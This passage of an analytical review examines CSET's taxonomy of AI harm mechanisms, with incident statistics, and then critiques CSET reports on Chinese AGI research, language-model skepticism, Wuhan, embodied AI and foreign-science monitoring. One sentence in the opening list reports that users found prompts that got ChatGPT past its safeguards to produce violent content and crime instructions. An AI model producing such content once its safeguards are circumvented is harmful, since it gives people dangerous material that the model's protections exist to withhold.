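- **Harm by design:** developers build a system for a harmful purpose. "Nudify" apps, which create sexual images of people without their consent, are an example.
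- **Misuse:** users turn a system to harmful ends that its developers didn't intend. In 2023, users of the forum 4chan made hateful and violent recordings in celebrities' voices with a speech generator from the company ElevenLabs.
- **Attacks on AI systems:** someone exploits a weakness in the system. Soon after ChatGPT's release, users found prompts that got around its safeguards and made it produce violent content and instructions for crimes.
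- **AI failure:** the system makes errors, breaks down or gives biased results. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set hours of home care for disabled people miscalculated them for more than 19 percent of beneficiaries, and the errors came to light only after a lawsuit.
- **Failure of human oversight:** people don't catch or correct the system's mistakes. Software meant to detect cheating on an English test for UK visas flagged 97 percent of recordings. Human reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government canceled thousands of visas.
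- **Integration harm:** the system works as intended but has harmful side effects where people use it. In Chicago, a gunshot detection system led to about 70 police dispatches a day. An evaluation found that officers then responded more slowly to emergency calls and were less likely to make an arrest.

Several mechanisms can contribute to the same incident. The Uber crash involved both an AI failure and a failure of human oversight, so fixing only the software would not address the safety driver's inattention.

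Hoffmann argues that people who focus on the technical failures of models will miss much of the harm. To check the six mechanisms, she classified 200 incidents picked at random from the database. AI failure was the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents, and the other 111, or 55.5 percent, did not involve one. The sample has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so people who focus on failures would miss between about 49 and 62 percent of the incidents in the database. The true figure could be higher still, because Hoffmann's broad definition of failure includes bias and declining performance.

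Experience with the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy supports her. The taxonomy is used to identify technical causes, and Paeth and colleagues found that it fits poorly with deepfakes and with harm to society as a whole, where the technology may have worked properly.

The sample is less informative about the other mechanisms. In 48 incidents, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm. She also assumed that harm was unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise, so some cases classified as integration harm may be harm by design. She suspects that the data understate integration harm because they come from the press, and such harm rarely makes a dramatic story. The argument therefore holds for the database, but the 55.5 percent shouldn't be taken as a worldwide estimate.

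Hoffmann's other main claim, that the risk of harm correlates only weakly with a model's capabilities, has much less support. Showing a correlation requires measuring both capabilities and rates of harm, and she measured neither. Her examples show that simple systems can do serious damage, but some of these systems may be too simple to count as AI under CSET's own taxonomy. For example, she describes how trolls mass-reported posts by minority creators and got TikTok to remove them. Removing a post once enough people complain sounds like a simple rule, which the taxonomy excludes.

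### Reuse by others

CSET's harm categories have remained in use since its annotation work ended. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, used ten of them to rate the severity of harm across the whole database, which Hoffmann and Frase had left for future work. Anthropic's Claude summarized each incident and identified the harm, then rated severity in a separate step using only that structured information, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors. Spot checks suggested that Claude's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20 percent of incidents.

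This work became MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which now has 13 categories, with psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse added. MIT says the tool's classifications match expert consensus about as well as two experts' classifications match each other, but it has not yet published the study. MIT still recommends treating trends as indicative.

Automation lets MIT cover far more incidents than CSET's annotators could, but the problems of definition remain. In its separate classification of risks, MIT labels the Uber crash "post-deployment", although Uber was still testing the car. In CSET's scheme, a developer's road test comes before deployment.

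ETO's AGORA archive labels AI laws by the kinds of harm they address. Its categories closely resemble CSET's and include the same unusual term, "detrimental content", so ETO probably drew on CSET's framework.

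## Assessing Chinese research aimed at AGI

CSET tried to establish what China's AI researchers are aiming for. China's 2017 AI plan lists general AI among its research topics, and leading Chinese scientists have spoken of building it. In *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), Hannas, Chang and colleagues collected statements from eleven of them. A year later, largely the same team examined whether published papers supported such statements.

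The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean general or general-purpose AI. In 2022, Hannas and colleagues avoided "AGI" and wrote about broadly capable AI that works autonomously in new situations, whether or not it resembles human intelligence. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as an example of the trend. In the team's 2025 reports, the goal is AI that matches human cognitive abilities. A paper that is good evidence of work toward broadly capable AI may therefore be poor evidence of work toward this later goal.

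### How CSET chose 850 papers

For *China's Cognitive AI Research*, published in July 2023, CSET built its collection in five main stages.

1. The researchers listed twelve topics that they thought bore on general AI and wrote search terms for each in Chinese and English. The topics included memory, perception, reasoning, artificial emotion, robotics and brain-like chips. Large language models came under a "generative" topic, which was not a focus.
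2. They searched CSET's corpus, CNKI, other collections of Chinese journals and the internet, and found about 500 documents. They removed neuroscience papers in which AI played only a supporting role, and set aside many papers on brain-computer interfaces for another study.
3. They scored the remaining papers. An expert's approval earned two points, and a high-ranking journal, national funding, frequent citation and frequent downloads earned one each. About a third of the papers reached the required three points.
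4. They searched for other work by the authors of those papers. This added about 130 documents and, after the removals, brought the total to 506.
5. They looked for more papers by leading scientists from CSET's earlier research, on the websites of AI institutes, under particular funding codes, and in English-language journals and conferences. After several rounds of pruning, they had 850 papers, nearly all from 2018 to 2022.

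The researchers chose papers by hand because the boundaries of AI are unclear, those of "advanced" AI are even less clear, and no search term separates innovative work from routine work. They discarded thousands of papers on subjects such as self-driving cars and drones. Many Chinese names look the same in Latin letters, and the team could not work out the Chinese characters for 30 percent of the first authors whose names appeared that way in English-language papers.

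These are fair reasons, but the approach makes the results harder to check. CSET offered its spreadsheet and papers for inspection, but acknowledged that outsiders can't reproduce the expert judgments behind them. There is also no error rate like the one ETO published for its AI safety classifier.

### What the papers support

CSET drew four conclusions:

- China is actively researching general AI.
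- A broad range of Chinese scientists take part.
- The research is most concentrated around Beijing.
- Foreign contributions help but are not the main driver.

The first conclusion is right in a modest sense. The researchers found papers on all twelve topics, with a spike in "pattern recognition learning", and 105 papers belonged to more than one topic. Another 61 papers discussed AGI without addressing a particular topic, which is direct evidence of interest in AGI.

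Most of the other papers are weaker evidence of work toward AGI. The team searched for each of the twelve topics, so it was likely to find papers on all of them. Many of the topics are also part of ordinary machine learning. Someone who works on few-shot learning, which means learning from a handful of examples, may just want a better image classifier. The team counted such papers as "brain-inspired" if they aimed at a human-like ability, even if they never mentioned the brain. It also attributed part of the spike in pattern recognition to papers on recognizing faces, gaits and emotions, a field it considered more political than exploratory.

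A similar search of American papers would almost certainly turn up work on the same twelve topics. CSET didn't run one, and said comparing China with the rest of the world was not a goal of the study. The 850 papers therefore show that Chinese scientists are working on these problems, but not whether they are ahead. Ynetnews' *China takes the lead in AI research, prompting concerns over global competition* nevertheless treated the number of papers as proof of a Chinese lead. It also placed 500 of the institutions in Beijing, although CSET found only 370 in all of China.

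The evidence for a broad talent base is similarly ambiguous. The papers have more than 2,000 authors, and the team recorded about 1,760 of them, usually three per paper. Only 245 of those recorded appear on two or more papers, and the other 86 percent or so appear on just one. That shows wide interest in the topics, but a single paper on computer vision is weak evidence that its author is an AGI researcher.

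Ten authors each had seven or more papers in the collection, including Xu Bo, the director of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (CASIA), and Huang Tiejun, then head of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. CSET noted that all ten had appeared in its earlier research, and took their presence as further support for China's claim to be working toward AGI. This reasoning is partly circular, because the team had searched for papers by leading scientists from that research. The same problem affects CSET's finding that 17 of the 20 organizations it had linked to AGI in 2022 appear in the collection.

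### Does Beijing account for 70 percent?

CSET reported that five Beijing institutions account for 587 of the papers, or 70 percent. They are Peking University (153 papers), CASIA (152), Tsinghua University (139), the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (104) and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, or BIGAI (39).

The figure of 587 is the sum of the five counts, so a paper with authors at two of the institutions counts twice. Such overlap must be common, because CSET's average of 3.9 papers for each of the 370 Chinese institutions gives a total of about 1,440, which is 170 percent of the actual number of papers.

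The five also have close ties. Xu Bo was director of CASIA and dean of the AI school at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (UCAS), and BIGAI works closely with Peking and Tsinghua. If every UCAS paper also listed CASIA, and every BIGAI paper also listed Peking or Tsinghua, the five would have at most 444 papers between them, or 52 percent.

Beijing would still be well ahead, since Zhejiang University, the leading institution outside Beijing, has only 61 papers. Part of that lead may come from how the team searched. Looking up other papers by authors already in the collection tends to add more from the same places, and CASIA publishes one of the English-language journals that the team searched.

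The conclusion about foreign contributions is the weakest of the four. The team collected papers by scientists with Chinese affiliations, so it was bound to find most of the work in Chinese institutions. It counted 66 papers with an American affiliation and 18 with a British one. These counts may be too low because the team recorded only some of each paper's authors.

Most of CSET's own caveats concern what it missed. Some strategic research is secret, and the team had no access to the full text of Chinese theses, which seemed from their titles to be more relevant than the journal articles. It also left out one possible path to AGI, linking human brains through computers. CSET warned too that imitating human cognition may not be the quickest or most likely path. This last caveat matters most for a reader who wants to know how close China is to AGI, because the study largely leaves out language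 models, the approach most companies were betting on.

### Chinese criticism of language models

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, January 2025) argued that American companies had committed almost entirely to language models, while China, with state backing, pursued several approaches at once.

CSET's main evidence is a set of statements by ten prominent scientists. Zhu Songchun, BIGAI's director, compared Chinese progress on language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon. Others complained that the models waste computing power, reason poorly or don't understand the physical world. A 2023 Beijing city government policy also called for "new paths" to general AI, including robots and brain-inspired systems, although four of the five measures in that part of the policy were about large models.

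The team then found 35 papers by searching CSET's corpus for terms combining AGI and language models, and 43 more through web searches. After removing 15 as off topic, it reviewed the remaining 63 and highlighted 24 that addressed the models' shortcomings.

This is good evidence that some influential Chinese scientists doubt that language models alone will lead to AGI, but it doesn't show how many do, because the team looked for critics and didn't count supporters. Several of the 24 papers are also about improving language models, including one on more efficient fine-tuning and a survey of research on hallucination. Tang Jie, one of the ten scientists, founded the language model company Zhipu and thinks that scaling "still has a long way to go", though he doubts that it is enough.

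The skepticism is not especially Chinese either, as Hannas and colleagues acknowledge by starting with Western critics. The alleged difference is in what each country funds, and the evidence for it is thin. Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that perhaps 30 to 40 percent of Chinese government spending on AGI goes to alternatives to large models. But he based this estimate on the number of items in funding documents, not the sums involved, and said nobody knows the exact figures.

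Zhu himself gives some reason to doubt that China's AI industry is already exploring several paths instead of following the American focus on language models. In CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, a translation of a Chinese article from January 2025, he argues that the industry should do this, and he would have less need to argue for it if it were already happening.

Hannas and colleagues suggest that China's breadth could give it an advantage, as early state investment did in solar panels. The comparison is weak, because solar panels already worked when China set out to make them cheaper, whereas nobody knows which of the alternatives, if any, leads to AGI. The team's technical case against language models is also weaker now, because models have become far better at reasoning since they made it, when OpenAI's o1 was new. The argument remains popular, and Caixin's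 *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (May 2026) again said that language models were hitting a wall.

### Wuhan as a test bed

Four months later, *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) described what the team saw as one of the alternatives in practice. It claimed that the city is a test bed for AGI that learns by interacting with a real environment, guided by values approved by the Communist Party.

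Two projects are central to the claim. In 2021, CASIA, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" to bring AI into Wuhan's industry and research. In 2022, Peking University and the city set up an institute, with Zhu as its chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator". The simulator's developers say it models a virtual society of millions of people so that officials can test policies and get early warning of problems. Version 1.0 existed by October 2024.

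Hannas and colleagues rely mostly on official statements, institute websites and Chinese news reports. These sources are adequate evidence that the projects exist and that their leaders talk about AGI, but much weaker evidence that the projects work. Figures such as the 300 companies using a Wuhan computing center show that businesses are adopting AI, not that the projects are progressing toward AGI. A simulator could also help officials manage a city without ever becoming more generally intelligent.

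The report says that China's main science funding agency has confirmed state backing for the simulator, but the passage it quotes from a January 2025 funding guide calls for realistic simulations with many AI agents and doesn't mention Wuhan or the project. The national rollout is a forecast based on the developers' ambitions and on earlier programs that spread from Wuhan.

### Embodied AI

*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, December 2025) argues that China treats embodied AI, which learns by acting in a physical or simulated environment, both as an industry and as a path to AGI. It cites government plans from 2023 onward, statements by scientists, new robotics centers in at least nine cities, and a count of papers.

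The scientists link embodied AI to AGI most clearly. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, for instance, wrote that embodied intelligence will push AI to the level of AGI. Some local governments also make the link, including Beijing and Shanghai, which both included embodied AI in their programs for general AI. The national documents in the report are mostly about robots and industry. The clearest exception is a 2024 guide to grading embodied systems, whose highest grade is AGI.

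The team counted papers by searching titles and abstracts for five Chinese and English terms, such as "embodied AI". They searched CNKI separately because it was no longer part of CSET's corpus. They kept papers from January 2022 to September 2025 with at least one Chinese affiliation. The number of papers rose from the second quarter of 2023 and spiked two years later. Tsinghua led with 43 papers, followed by Peking University with 26.

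This search improves on the set of 850 papers because other researchers can repeat it. But like CSET's keyword counts for trustworthy AI, it partly measures how fashionable a term is. The government had just endorsed "embodied AI", and some researchers may have started to use the term for their robotics work without changing what they do. There is again no count for another country for comparison.

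Hannas and colleagues are more cautious here than in the earlier reports. They say it is hard to tell how well Chinese systems apply what they learn in simulation to the real world. They also acknowledge that embodied AI may produce better robots without bringing AGI closer.

### Does China put applications first?

Many China specialists think talk of a Chinese race to AGI gets the country's priorities wrong. According to AEI's *China's AI Strategy* (2025), Chinese policymakers care far more about spreading AI through the economy in the near term than about AGI. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of a shared race powerful but misleading.

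Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) gives the fullest version of this view. It describes Chinese companies as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. They talk about AGI less often, though the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba are exceptions. One reason is that the state's "AI Plus" initiative promotes AI in manufacturing, health care and other sectors. Another is that Chinese companies have less money and fewer advanced chips than US companies. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

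Some analysts see embodied AI mainly as an economic policy. In *Embodied AI*, Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025) present it as a possible answer to slow growth and an aging population, and say it could, in theory, also help China in a race to AGI. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, likewise lists AGI only as a possible benefit.

In a 2025 article responding to American commentators, CSET argued that China is pursuing both AGI and the spread of AI through society. It agreed that China is ahead in spreading AI and that American companies focus too narrowly on language models, but denied that China had played down AGI. It said that Chinese scientists see no conflict between the two aims, since factory robots would serve both if embodied AI is a path to AGI.

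Matthew Johnson, who is not at CSET, reached a similar conclusion from policy documents. His *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) traces the goal from the 2017 plan to the AI Plus policy of August 2025. His evidence is strong for local governments. The city of Beijing helped found BIGAI in 2020, and both Beijing and Shanghai later adopted programs that named general AI. For the central government, he relies more on interpretation. He acknowledges that Xi Jinping's 2018 speech on AI didn't use the term AGI, and he infers the goal of AGI from the 2025 policy's emphasis on AI agents and large models.

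Another piece of direct evidence is an April 2023 Politburo meeting, chaired by Xi, that called for attention to the development of general AI. The consultancy Sinolytics also notes this, but says the central government has still not formally made AGI a policy goal.

The reply refutes the claim that China isn't interested in AGI. It is much weaker against the claim that applications come first, because a government can pursue two aims and care far more about one. On the published evidence, the central government does seem to put applications first, while some cities, institutes and companies openly pursue AGI. Figures on how much money and computing power go to each aim could change that assessment, but neither side has them.

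### A program to monitor foreign science

All of these reports call on the United States to follow Chinese research more closely through public sources. Hannas used to be the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China, and CSET's summary of the 2023 study describes it as a one-off demonstration in search of a long-term sponsor. The reports are thus partly a pitch for a program their authors want, which is relevant when weighing their claims about what China might achieve.

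The 2022 report proposed a "watchboard", a database of people, institutions and research with indicators that would alert analysts to important changes. Hannas and colleagues argued for it by citing what they had missed in Wuhan. In 2021, they were surprised to find that a school at Wuhan University ranked second in China for AI papers in CNKI journals. They had also missed the announcement of Wuhan's general AI platform that May.

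By 2023, CSET had expanded its proposal to a national program. It wanted a professional staff to monitor foreign technology in general, within an institution that would bring together the federal government, universities and policy institutes. It admitted that its own method took too much labor to continue without automation and wider support. ETO's Scout tool covers a small part of the task.

The team's best argument is that countries can't rely on an agreement to limit AI if they can't check what the others are doing. CSET also warned the American and Chinese governments against hiding research, citing the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead. CSET wanted American scientists to seek contact with their Chinese counterparts, including on AI safety.

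This argument holds whether or not China is close to AGI, and China's restrictions on access to CNKI have strengthened it. Hannas and colleagues made the most useful additions in the December 2025 report, which called for a program to compare Chinese work with research elsewhere and test China's claimed achievements against benchmarks. Their own studies do neither, and collecting more Chinese papers and announcements would not fill the gap.
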